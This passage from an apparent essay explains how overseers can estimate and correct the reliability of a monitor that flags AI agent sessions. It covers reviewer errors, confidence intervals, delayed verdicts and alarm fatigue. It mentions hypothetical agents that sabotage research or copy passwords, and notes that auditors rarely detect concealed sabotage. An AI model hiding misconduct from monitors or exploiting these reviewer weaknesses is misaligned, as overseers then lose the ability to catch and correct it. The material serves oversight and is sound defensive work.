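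Feedback doesn't explain everything. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the category when the feedback stopped. Radiologists get only partial feedback in their daily work but still miss rare cancers. Perhaps they learned during training how rare cancer is and kept the stricter standard.

Reviewers who widen their idea of misconduct record false alarms as true, which makes the measured PPV too high, while those who miss rare misconduct record true alarms as false, which makes it too low. Widening seems the more likely problem because few overseers learn quickly how their cases turned out.

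Widening also distorts the tally more, because there are many more false alarms than true ones to misjudge. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms in the running example and 5% of the false ones, they record 131 alarms as true, of which 81 are real and 50 are mistakes. Confirming 8% of the false alarms instead of 5% would add 30 mistakes. The share of true alarms they confirm would have to fall from 90% to 60% to lower the tally by about as much.

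A widening of the reviewers' standard can even hide an improvement in the agents. If misconduct became ten times rarer, the monitor would raise about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, for a PPV of 0.9%. But if the reviewers' standard widened until they confirmed 12% of the false alarms, they would record 128 true alarms, almost the same as before. To detect a change in the standard, the overseer can mix some of last year's sessions into this year's work and check whether reviewers still give them the same verdicts.

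True cases are much rarer among silent sessions than among alarms. About one alarm in twelve is true, roughly the rarity in the experiment with blue dots, but only about one silent session in 9,900 contains misconduct. A reviewer is therefore much more likely to miss misconduct when reading silent sessions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who finds no misconduct in the silent sessions therefore has even weaker evidence than the sample size suggests.

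### How well careful reviewers do

Shenoy and colleagues measured how well people could judge whether a research project had been sabotaged, which is a very hard task. Their 25 auditors carried out 104 audits, spending 90 minutes on each. The auditors had the full record of the work, could use AI assistants and could rerun experiments. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and they ended each audit by rating how likely sabotage was.

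The median rating was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. A common summary of such ratings is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged project has a higher rating than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. They scored 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.56 after an hour, but the improvement was too uncertain to show that longer reviews help.

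The auditors flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones, using a rating of 50% as the cut-off. The likelihood ratio of their flags is therefore only about 1.6, compared with 90 for the monitor in the running example. If 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, a flag would raise the probability of sabotage only from 1% to 1.6%, so only 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be right.

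If reviewers confirmed the running example's alarms at these rates, they would record about 49 of the 90 true alarms and 347 of the 999 false ones as true. The measured PPV would be 36% instead of 8.3%. Reviewers would probably judge most alarms more accurately than this. The auditors were looking for sabotage that an expert had tried to hide, while an agent that copies a password may leave a plain record in the log. The auditors had also been told to expect sabotage half the time, and would probably have flagged fewer projects if they had expected it to be rare. But an overseer whose monitor looks for deliberate concealment shouldn't assume that careful reading will show whether an alarm was true.

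### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

An overseer who knows how often reviewers make mistakes can correct the PPV for them. With $s$ for the share of true alarms that reviewers confirm and $e$ for the share of false alarms they confirm by mistake,

$$\text{measured PPV} = s\times\text{PPV} + e\times(1-\text{PPV}).$$

For the reviewers who confirm 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, this gives the 131 alarms out of 1,089, or 12.0%. Solving for the real PPV gives

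$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{measured PPV} - e}{s - e}.$$

The overseer subtracts 5 percentage points from 12.0% and divides the result by 0.85, which gives 8.2%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If the overseer checked some alarms more often than others, the formula should use the weighted measured PPV.

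The answer is only as accurate as the two error rates. The table shows how the answer changes for the same measured PPV of 12.0% when the overseer assumes different error rates.

| True alarms confirmed ($s$) | False alarms confirmed ($e$) | Corrected PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 2% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 8% | 4.9% |

The share of false alarms that reviewers confirm matters most, and it is hard to measure precisely. If reviewers judged 200 alarms that the overseer knew to be false and confirmed ten, the real rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The corrected PPV could then be anywhere from 4.9% to 11.4%. A corrected PPV below zero means that at least one of the assumed rates is wrong or that the sample was too small.

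The correction also magnifies chance errors in the measured PPV, because it divides them by $s - e$. This makes little difference when $s - e$ is 0.85. For auditors like those in Shenoy and colleagues' study, $s - e$ is about 0.2, so an error of two percentage points would become one of ten.

The overseer can estimate reviewers' error rates by having the most experienced staff re-examine a random sample of the alarms reviewers confirmed and another of those they rejected. Alternatively, the overseer can plant test cases whose answers are known. A practice set in which half the alarms are true could give misleading rates, because reviewers may judge differently when true alarms are common.

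### Second reviewers and hidden scores

A second reviewer can catch some of the first one's mistakes. Chen and Howe describe the system at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where two radiologists read each breast scan and a third decides when they disagree. If three reviewers in the running example each confirmed 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, and their mistakes were unrelated, this system would confirm 97% of the true alarms and 0.7% of the false ones. The measured PPV would be 8.7%, close to the real 8.3%, but the reviewing would take more than twice as much work as it would with one reviewer.

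Reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Wolfe and colleagues found that a second searcher usually misses the same rare targets as the first, so Chen and Howe consider double reading a poor remedy for the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers. Only one improved detection, and it also increased false alarms.

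Double review would also help less if the same false alarms fooled both reviewers. Suppose 30 of the 50 false alarms that a typical reviewer confirms would fool every reviewer. Double review would then lower the measured PPV only from 12.0% to 10.9%.

Double review helps more when reviewers notice different things. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, auditors also had to explain what was wrong with a project, and their explanations scored 21.9% on average. Taking the better of two auditors' answers for each flaw raised the score to 33.9%, though this assumes someone could tell which answer was better.

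It takes less work to give only the confirmed alarms a second review and count an alarm as true if both reviewers confirm it. In the running example, this adds 131 reviews instead of more than a thousand. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the measured PPV is 6.9%, which is too low because each review rejects some true alarms. The overseer can correct it with the same formula, using 81% as the chance that both reviewers confirm a true alarm and 0.25% as the chance that both confirm a false one. Under any system, reviewers should record their verdicts before they discuss a case, or the second reviewer may just repeat the first one's opinion.

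The monitor's suspicion score can sway a reviewer in the same way. A person who sees a score of 97 out of 100 before reading the session may look for reasons to agree with it, and their verdict is then no longer an independent check on the monitor. Fogliato and colleagues had participants make their own predictions before seeing the algorithm's, partly because Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that this order reduces overreliance.

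Visible scores would distort the PPV for each score group as well as the overall PPV. Of the 189 alarms with high scores, 60 are true, and of the 900 with low scores, 30 are true. Suppose that reviewers who can see the scores confirm 95% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones in the high-score group, but only 60% and 1% in the low-score group. The measured PPV would be 44% instead of 32% for high-score alarms, and 3.0% instead of 3.3% for low-score alarms. The overseer would conclude that the score separates true alarms from false ones better than it does, and might stop checking low-score alarms.

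The overseer can hide the monitor's score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, then reveal it and let the reviewer record a second one. The first verdict goes into the tally, and the second can guide what to do about the session. Reviewers will still know that the monitor flagged every session they read, unless the overseer mixes in some that it didn't flag. But adding those makes true cases rarer, which could itself shift reviewers' judgement.

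If reviewers see nothing the monitor produced, they may never find the one step that matters in a session with thousands. Showing them which steps to read, but not the monitor's score or reasons, keeps much of the help while giving them less of its judgment to copy.

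## Estimating from few and late results

Suppose an overseer draws 50 of the running example's alarms at random, and reviewers judge them all correctly. If four are true, the estimated PPV is 8%, close to the real 8.3%. But another 50 alarms from the same monitor could easily have included two or seven true ones, so the overseer needs a range as well as an estimate.

Textbooks usually calculate the range by adding and subtracting a margin of error, which here gives 0.5% to 15.5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this method is unreliable, especially for small shares. With a real share of 0.5% and a sample of 592 cases, the "95%" interval contains the real share only 79% of the time. If none of the checked alarms is true, the margin is zero, as if the overseer had proved that the monitor's alarms are never right.

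One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With $x$ true alarms among $n$ checked, $\hat{p}$ for the share $x/n$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

For four true alarms in 50, the interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The PPV is therefore still very uncertain after 50 checks, since it could plausibly be as low as one true alarm in 33 or as high as about one in five. The interval's centre is 11%, higher than the observed 8%, because the formula in effect adds about two true alarms and two false ones to the record.

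Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many checks. If 16 of 200 checked alarms are true, the range is 5% to 13%. If 64 of 800 are true, it is 6% to 10%. These ranges account only for chance in which alarms were sampled, and reviewers' mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

### Combining a starting estimate with counts

An overseer who made a starting estimate before the first alarm can combine it with the counts. The standard method is the beta-binomial update, which treats the starting estimate as if it came from alarms the overseer had already checked. If the estimate is worth $a$ true alarms and $b$ false ones, then after $n$ real checks with $x$ true alarms,

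$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{a + x}{a + b + n}.$$

The name comes from two probability distributions. A beta distribution describes how likely the overseer thinks each possible PPV is, and a binomial distribution describes how many true alarms a random sample is likely to contain at a given PPV. The updated beliefs also follow a beta distribution, with $a + x$ in place of $a$ and $b + n - x$ in place of $b$, so the overseer can repeat the calculation as more results come in.

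Suppose two overseers each start with an estimate of 20%. One has little confidence in it and gives it the weight of ten alarms, two true and eight false. After four true alarms in 50, this overseer's estimate falls to 6 out of 60, or 10%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 19%. The other gives the 20% the weight of 200 alarms, 40 of them true. After the same results, this overseer's estimate falls only to 44 out of 250, or 17.6%, with a range of about 13% to 23%. The real PPV of 8.3% is well below that range.

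Giving a starting estimate more weight helps if it is roughly right. As noted earlier, twenty checked alarms will all be false 18% of the time. After such a run, a starting estimate of 8.3% would drop to 3.1% if the overseer had given it the weight of 12 alarms, but only to 7.1% with the weight of 120.

The weight should therefore depend on where the estimate came from. A PPV measured last month on the same agents deserves a lot of weight, but one based on another company's base rate deserves very little, because the borrowed base rates discussed earlier gave PPVs from 39% to 94% for the same monitor.

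Overseers sometimes try to avoid choosing a starting assumption by using a "noninformative" one, meant to express no opinion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different noninformative assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event hasn't yet occurred. After twenty false alarms, starting from one true and one false alarm gives an estimate of 4.5%, while starting from half of each gives 2.4%. The paper recommends using all the available information and reporting the full uncertainty.

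### Why rare events can seem even rarer

Most overseers open some alarms, form an impression of how often they are right and decide how to treat the rest without calculating anything. Psychologists call these choices "decisions from experience", as opposed to "decisions from description", in which people read the probabilities.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half clicked on two buttons to sample the outcomes for as long as they liked, then chose one button to play for money.

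In one problem, students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% risk of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes instead. The students who sampled behaved as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

One reason is that the students took small samples. The median student drew 15 times, about seven from each button, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13.

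The arithmetic is similar for alarms. An overseer in the running example who opens seven alarms has a 55% chance of finding no true ones. Among overseers who open 15, about 64% will find one or none, which is a smaller share than the real 8.3%. The average across many overseers would still be right, because a few would find three or four true alarms and overestimate the PPV. But a typical overseer with a short record will think the monitor is worse than it is.

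Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost the whole effect. According to prospect theory, people who know the odds give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the students' choices using the frequencies each student had actually seen, and found that most choices then agreed with the theory. They also ran a version in which 46 students estimated the frequencies after sampling. The median correlation between the frequencies each student saw and reported was 0.97. On this account, the students knew what was in their samples, but the samples were unrepresentative.

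Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, tested the argument on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They agreed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people decided how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

However, a difference remained even when people had seen an outcome about as often as its true probability implied, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the explanation is unclear. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people who learned from experience gave rare events too little weight, and 14 found that they gave too much. The difference was about 20 percentage points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were risky.

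An experiment on checking suggests that a long record doesn't always help either. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev had 48 people decide 100 times whether to accept an offer immediately or check it first for a small cost. One offer in ten contained a hidden charge large enough to make checking slightly better on average. After every decision, participants saw what both choices would have earned.

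In the first round, 71% of participants checked. By the third, only 23% did, and the average over all 100 rounds was 41%. Participants would have seen about ten hidden charges each, so they didn't lack information. Roth and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people rely on at most nine remembered rounds. An overseer who judged the running example's monitor by nine remembered alarms would have a 46% chance of remembering no true ones. But checking was only slightly better than not checking in this experiment, so people might behave differently when missing a case would do serious harm.

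A dramatic case may also be easier to remember. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) reports an experiment in which people again acted as if rare events were rarer than they were, but less so when the rare event was also extreme. An overseer might therefore remember the one alarm that exposed a major theft and forget several that exposed minor misconduct.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a pattern that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Evrev reported in 2015. Just after a rare event, people choose as if another one had become less likely, especially about three rounds later. They then act as if it were increasingly likely, peaking after 12 to 15 rounds. The error-correction rule predicts the opposite, a jump after the event followed by a slow decline. If overseers followed the reported pattern, they would be most sceptical shortly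 after the monitor had been right.

An overseer can avoid much of this by recording every result and deciding in advance how many alarms to check. Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes had more influence than earlier ones when people chose when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This is probably because people who can choose when to stop tend to stop just after a striking result.

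### What finding no misses can show

Checks of silent sessions will usually find no misses. Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule of three for such cases: if an event hasn't happened in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its probability is about $3/n$. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for $n$ above 30.

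The rule comes from finding the rate at which an event would have a 5% chance of not appearing. If misses make up a share $m$ of silent sessions, the chance of finding none in $n$ random checks is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $m \approx 3/n$ when $n$ is large.

Suppose reviewers open 3,000 random silent sessions and find no misconduct. The rule puts the share of misses at no more than 0.1%. The running example has 98,911 silent sessions, so there could still be about 99 misses. With 90 true alarms, the monitor's hit rate would then be 48%, so the overseer can't rule out that the monitor overlooks more than half of the misconduct.

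To show that the hit rate is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to open about 13,000 silent sessions and find no misses. Even the real monitor would pass that test only about a quarter of the time, because a sample that large would usually contain at least one of its ten misses.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they open. If they recognise only half, finding none in 3,000 sessions is as informative as perfect reviewers finding none in 1,500. The limit then doubles to 0.2%, or about 198 misses, and the hit rate could be as low as 31%.

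The rule of three gives an upper limit, which overseers shouldn't use as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose the 3,000 checks came from five departments of equal size, with 600 checks in each. The limit for each department would be 0.5%, and the five limits would add up to 495 possible misses, while a single limit based on all 3,000 checks allows only 99.

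A starting estimate can narrow the range. The monitor's test results and the base rate suggest about one miss in 10,000 silent sessions. If the overseer gives that estimate the weight of 10,000 checks and then finds no misses in 3,000 more, the updated estimate is one in 13,000, or about eight misses a month. The upper limit falls to about 23 misses a month, which corresponds to a hit rate of 80%.

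But most of that confidence comes from the test results. If the agents had begun to misbehave in a way the test didn't include, the starting estimate would be wrong and the lower limit would be misleading. The overseer should also report the figure from the 3,000 checks alone.

### When verdicts arrive late

In the cases discussed so far, each verdict came soon after the alarm. Experiments suggest that even short delays in feedback can impair learning. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* describes a 2003 experiment by Maddox and colleagues in which people tried to learn to sort images into categories. They improved when feedback came half a second after each answer, but showed no evidence of learning when it came after 2.5 seconds or more.

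The effect of deferring feedback depends on what people have to learn. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had students sort rectangles filled with dots. Some could use a simple rule about size, while others had to combine size with the density of the dots. Half of each group got feedback after every answer, and the other half after every six answers.

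With the simple rule, delaying feedback made almost no difference by the end, when students got 84% of answers right with the delay and 85% without it. When students had to combine the two cues, accuracy was 71% with the delay and 82% without it. The delay probably lowered accuracy by more than this, because the figures leave out 11 students who hadn't learned the task, and eight of them were in the group that combined cues with delayed feedback.

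Besides the delay, the students had the disadvantage of not knowing which answers were wrong. After each set of six, they heard a tone for each right answer and then a different tone for each wrong one. An overseer who gets a monthly summary showing that 17 of 200 alarms were true has the same problem. The summary is enough to estimate the PPV but not to learn which details make an alarm more likely to be true. For that, the overseer needs each verdict alongside the original alarm.

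Delay can also distort the PPV, even with perfect records, if true and false alarms take different amounts of time to settle. Reviewers can often close a false alarm in a day, once they see that the user gave permission, but confirming a true one may take weeks of interviews and log searches.

Suppose reviewers in the running example close all 999 false alarms in the month they occur. Of the 90 true alarms, they confirm 18 in the same month, 36 in the next, 27 in the month after that and the last 9 in the fourth. At the end of June, the overseer's records would look like this:

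| Month of alarm | Confirmed true | Closed as false | Still open | True share of closed alarms | Possible PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 | 999 | 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| April | 81 | 999 | 9 | 7.5% | 7.4% to 8.3% |
| May | 54 | 999 | 36 | 5.1% | 5.0% to 8.3% |
| June | 18 | 999 | 72 | 1.8% | 1.7% to 8.3% |

An overseer who looked only at closed alarms would think the monitor had been getting worse since March, although its PPV hadn't changed. The last column gives a range to prevent this mistake, as for the undecided alarms earlier. The top of each range equals the real PPV only because every open alarm in this example is true, which the overseer couldn't know in June.

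Grouping the results by the month of the verdict doesn't solve the problem, because it works only while nothing changes. In that case, reviewers confirm 90 alarms each month, including some from earlier months, and close 999. But suppose misconduct becomes ten times as common in July. Reviewers would that month confirm 180 of July's 900 true alarms and 72 from earlier months, and close 990 false ones. The PPV would appear to be 20%, although 47.6% of July's alarms were true.

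Grouping alarms by the month they were raised lets the overseer correct for the delay. If reviewers usually confirm a fifth of a month's true alarms by the end of that month, and they confirmed 180 of July's alarms by the end of July, the overseer can estimate that about 900 of July's alarms were true. This assumes that reviewers kept their usual pace. If the extra alarms slowed them so that they confirmed only a tenth, the estimate would be half the real number. The overseer should show the estimate next to the count of open alarms, so that others can see how much of it depends on that assumption.

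### When the PPV changes

Results from a year ago may come from a monitor and agents that no longer exist, so the overseer has to decide how far back to count. The period counted is called the window. A long window, like a low learning rate, gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to reflect a change.

Suppose reviewers check 200 random alarms a month and judge them immediately. The table shows the estimate's typical error while the PPV stays at 8.3%, and the average estimate one month after misconduct becomes ten times as common, which raises the PPV to 47.6%.

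| Window | Typical error with no change | Estimate one month after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One month | about 2 points | 47.6% |
| Three months | about 1 point | 21% |
| Twelve months | about half a point | 12% |

The one-month window looks best in the last column because the change is so large. With smaller changes, it would often mislead, because two successive months' estimates typically differ by two or three percentage points even when nothing has changed. An overseer who reacted to every such difference would mostly be reacting to chance. It might take several months of checks to establish that the PPV had fallen from 8.3% to 6%.

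The overseer can gradually reduce the weight of old results instead of dropping them all at once. If they halve all the old counts each month before adding the new ones, the estimate eventually becomes as steady as one from a three-month window. One month after the rise, it would average 28%, compared with 21% for the window. But old results always keep some weight, so after three months it would average 43%, while the window would have caught up completely.

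When verdicts arrive late, the overseer can report the complete figure for March and a less certain estimate for June, but should label each so that readers don't confuse them.

When the overseer knows about a change, they should start a new count on the day it happens, which makes a window unnecessary. If the developer adopts the stricter threshold described earlier, the monitor raises about 170 alarms a month, 70 of them true, for a PPV of about 41%. Suppose the overseer has checked 600 alarms under the old threshold, of which 50 (about 8%) were true, and now checks all 170 new ones. Pooling the results gives 120 true alarms out of 770, or 16%, which is wrong for both thresholds.

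The old results can still be useful if the overseer kept the suspicion scores, because any alarm that passes a stricter threshold would also have passed the old one. Of the 600 old alarms, about 94 would have passed the new threshold, and about 39 of those were true, which gives the right PPV of 41% before any new alarms arrive. This doesn't work for a looser threshold, because the additional alarms will come from sessions that didn't raise alarms before, which reviewers mostly never opened.

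A new version of the monitor poses a similar problem. The developer can run it on old sessions that already have verdicts, but it may also flag sessions nobody has reviewed, and reviewers would have to check a sample of those. If the agents change, old sessions may no longer resemble new ones, so the overseer needs new results.

When a new agent replaces an old one, the overseer can use the old PPV (the share of alarms that were true) as a weak starting estimate. Suppose 50 of the old agent's 600 alarms were true, and 20 of the new agent's first 60 are true. If the overseer scales the old record down to 2 true alarms in 24, the new estimate is 22 out of 84, or 26%. Keeping the old record at full weight would give 70 out of 660, or 11%. The overseer should store the threshold, the monitor's version and the agent's version with every alarm so that these corrections are possible.

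## Deciding when to respond, and what alarm fatigue does

An overseer who has estimated the PPV still has to decide whether alarms that are usually false are worth checking. The answer depends on what a check costs and how much it can save. If a check costs $C$ and catching a true alarm avoids a loss of $L$, the overseer should check when

$$\text{PPV} > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a check in the running example takes 50 dollars' worth of a reviewer's time, and catching a bad session avoids 5,000 dollars of damage. The threshold is then 1%, so alarms with a PPV of 8.3% are well worth checking. Checking all 1,089 would cost about 54,000 dollars and avoid 450,000 dollars of damage, saving about 396,000 dollars overall. An overseer who matched their response rate to the PPV, as most of Bliss and colleagues' students did, would catch only about 7 of the 90 bad sessions and save about 33,000 dollars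 overall.

A rough estimate of the PPV is often good enough for this decision. Four true alarms in 50 checks left a range of 3% to 19%, all above the 1% threshold. The estimate needs to be more precise when the PPV is close to the threshold. If misconduct became ten times rarer, the PPV would fall to 0.9%, and checking every alarm would cost slightly more than it saved.

The overseer can apply the same rule to groups of cases. The 900 low-score alarms have a PPV of 3.3%, so they are worth checking too. Only one silent session in about 9,900 contains misconduct, so a $50 check of one avoids about 50 cents of damage on average, and is worth paying for only because of what the overseer learns about the monitor.

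The loss in the formula includes only the damage that a check would prevent. If half the damage has already happened by the time a reviewer opens the session, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. If instead reviewers recognise only 60% of true alarms, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.7%. The cost includes whatever else the reviewer could have done with the time. An overseer with time for only 200 checks can't open every alarm that is worth opening.

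Some responses need a much higher PPV than checking does. Suppose the overseer can suspend an agent without reading the session, which prevents the damage but wastes $1,000 of work if the alarm is false. Suspending immediately is cheaper than checking first only if the PPV is above 95%. The overseer should check first if the PPV is between 1% and 95%.

### When villagers should keep coming

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the cost rule to Aesop's fable. They assumed that each call costs six villagers an hour of work worth $10 each, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and an attack costs $600, so the villagers' threshold is 60/600, or 10%. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and the villagers should come, even though up to 90% of the calls could be false.

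In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop responding after two or three false calls. That is very little evidence, because even if one call in ten was right, the first three would all be false 73% of the time. But the boy was lying, and villagers who knew that would have had good reason to stay at home.

Roulston and Smith were mainly interested in weather warnings, where a forecaster has to allow for people who stop responding after false alarms. In their simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts issuing warnings. If warnings start at 30%, then 30% of people respond. When responding costs almost nothing, the loss avoided is proportional to

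$$t\,(1-t^2),$$

where $t$ is the warning threshold. The first factor is the response rate, and the second reflects how much of the danger the warnings cover. The product is largest at a threshold of about 58%, although the cost rule alone would recommend a warning at almost any probability. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather.

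In Roulston and Smith's model, a stricter threshold helped much less when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. The best threshold then reduced the expected cost by less than 5%, because there were few confident warnings to issue. Roulston and Smith assumed the link between false alarms and responses and did not measure it.

The developer in the running example has a similar choice between the original monitor and one with the stricter threshold described earlier, which gives 70 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If the overseer checks every alarm, the stricter monitor saves about 342,000 dollars a month, less than the original's 396,000. But if the original's false alarms lead the overseer to check only a random 85% of its alarms or fewer, and the overseer would check all of the stricter monitor's alarms, the stricter monitor saves more.

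### How false alarms change responses

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they would get an electric shock, called off the shock, and then warned them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear after the second warning. This suggests that a false alarm makes the next one less credible, but a person who is less frightened may still respond.

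Manzey and colleagues measured responses in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. A red light warned that a container of product was faulty, and a green light indicated that it was fine. The students had to decide whether to send each container back while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. Different groups had alarms with PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The students practised with feedback and then saw the true figures, so mistaken beliefs about the PPV can't explain much of what they did.

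In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% acted on only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had PPVs of 70% and 90% acted on nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

Ignoring the alarms was sensible in most cases. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so acting on an alarm was the better choice only if the PPV was above 50%. Ignoring the alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. In a real plant, where missing a fault could do far more harm than a false alarm, the same behaviour could be disastrous.

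In the second experiment, 80 students could check each container, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored more than nine in ten. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, compared with 87% at a PPV of 90%, when they often acted without checking.

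These students probably checked too much. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring an alarm was right nine times in ten, so a check added only 0.4 points to the expected score. A check took eight seconds, in which a student could earn about one point on the arithmetic task. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people find it worse to miss a fault by ignoring an alarm than to send back a good container by obeying one, even when the penalties are equal.

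In the third experiment, making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. In the fourth, adding another task reduced it more. Students in the group with a PPV of 10% now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. Students with a PPV of 30% still checked most alarms. An employer who wants overseers to keep checking unreliable alarms may therefore gain more by reducing their other work than by making each check a few seconds faster.

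False alarms might also make people rely less on the monitor's silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students monitor a simulated system while doing a tracking task. Automation that raised many false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while automation that missed many faults seemed to reduce only reliance. This agrees with the experiment on red and green cues described earlier, in which a less reliable red cue made students give less weight to the green one.

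Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In their first experiment, every student with an NPV of 86% or more relied on the green light, however many of the red lights were false. But the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights, because both followed from a low base rate. That could have hidden any harm false alarms did to reliance on the green light, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't designed the experiments to detect it.

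Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close, and expected to find a cry-wolf effect. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58% at different control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

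Controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so they can judge an alert almost immediately, much like the students who could check. Also, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true. In the running example, the monitor's PPV is 8.3% and the overseer usually knows nothing about a session until the monitor flags it, so the controllers' results may not apply to that overseer.

### What hospital studies have measured

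For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using written criteria and the stored heart traces. When two of them judged the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time.

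They found that 88.8% of these alarms were false, for a PPV of about 11%. The PPV was 68% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, but only 3% for an abnormally slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia. A nurse who treated all heart alarms as 11% reliable would trust the ventricular fibrillation alarms far too little and the ventricular bradycardia alarms far too much.

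A single patient, whose heart signal was weak in most leads, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. Because the study didn't record how nurses responded, it can show that they hear many false alarms but not that the alarms wear them down.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital to measure how nurses responded to alarms. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long nurses took to come to the patient or look in.

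Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when the same patient had recently had more "nonactionable" alarms, meaning alarms that required no treatment or consultation. The table gives response times from a statistical model of 647 alarms.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
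| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The ward's raw figures are less consistent. As the number of recent alarms increased, the median response time rose from 9.8 minutes to 11.6, then fell to 8.3. The slowest responses account for the trend. In the group with the highest number of recent alarms, a quarter of responses took about 58 minutes or longer, compared with 18 minutes or longer in the group with the lowest. The highest group also contained only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care.

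Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the delays, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness. A nurse may also have learned, correctly, that one restless child's alarms rarely indicate a problem. Only 1% of the ward's alarms required action, so responding slowly was often reasonable, though dangerous when the nurse misjudged an alarm.

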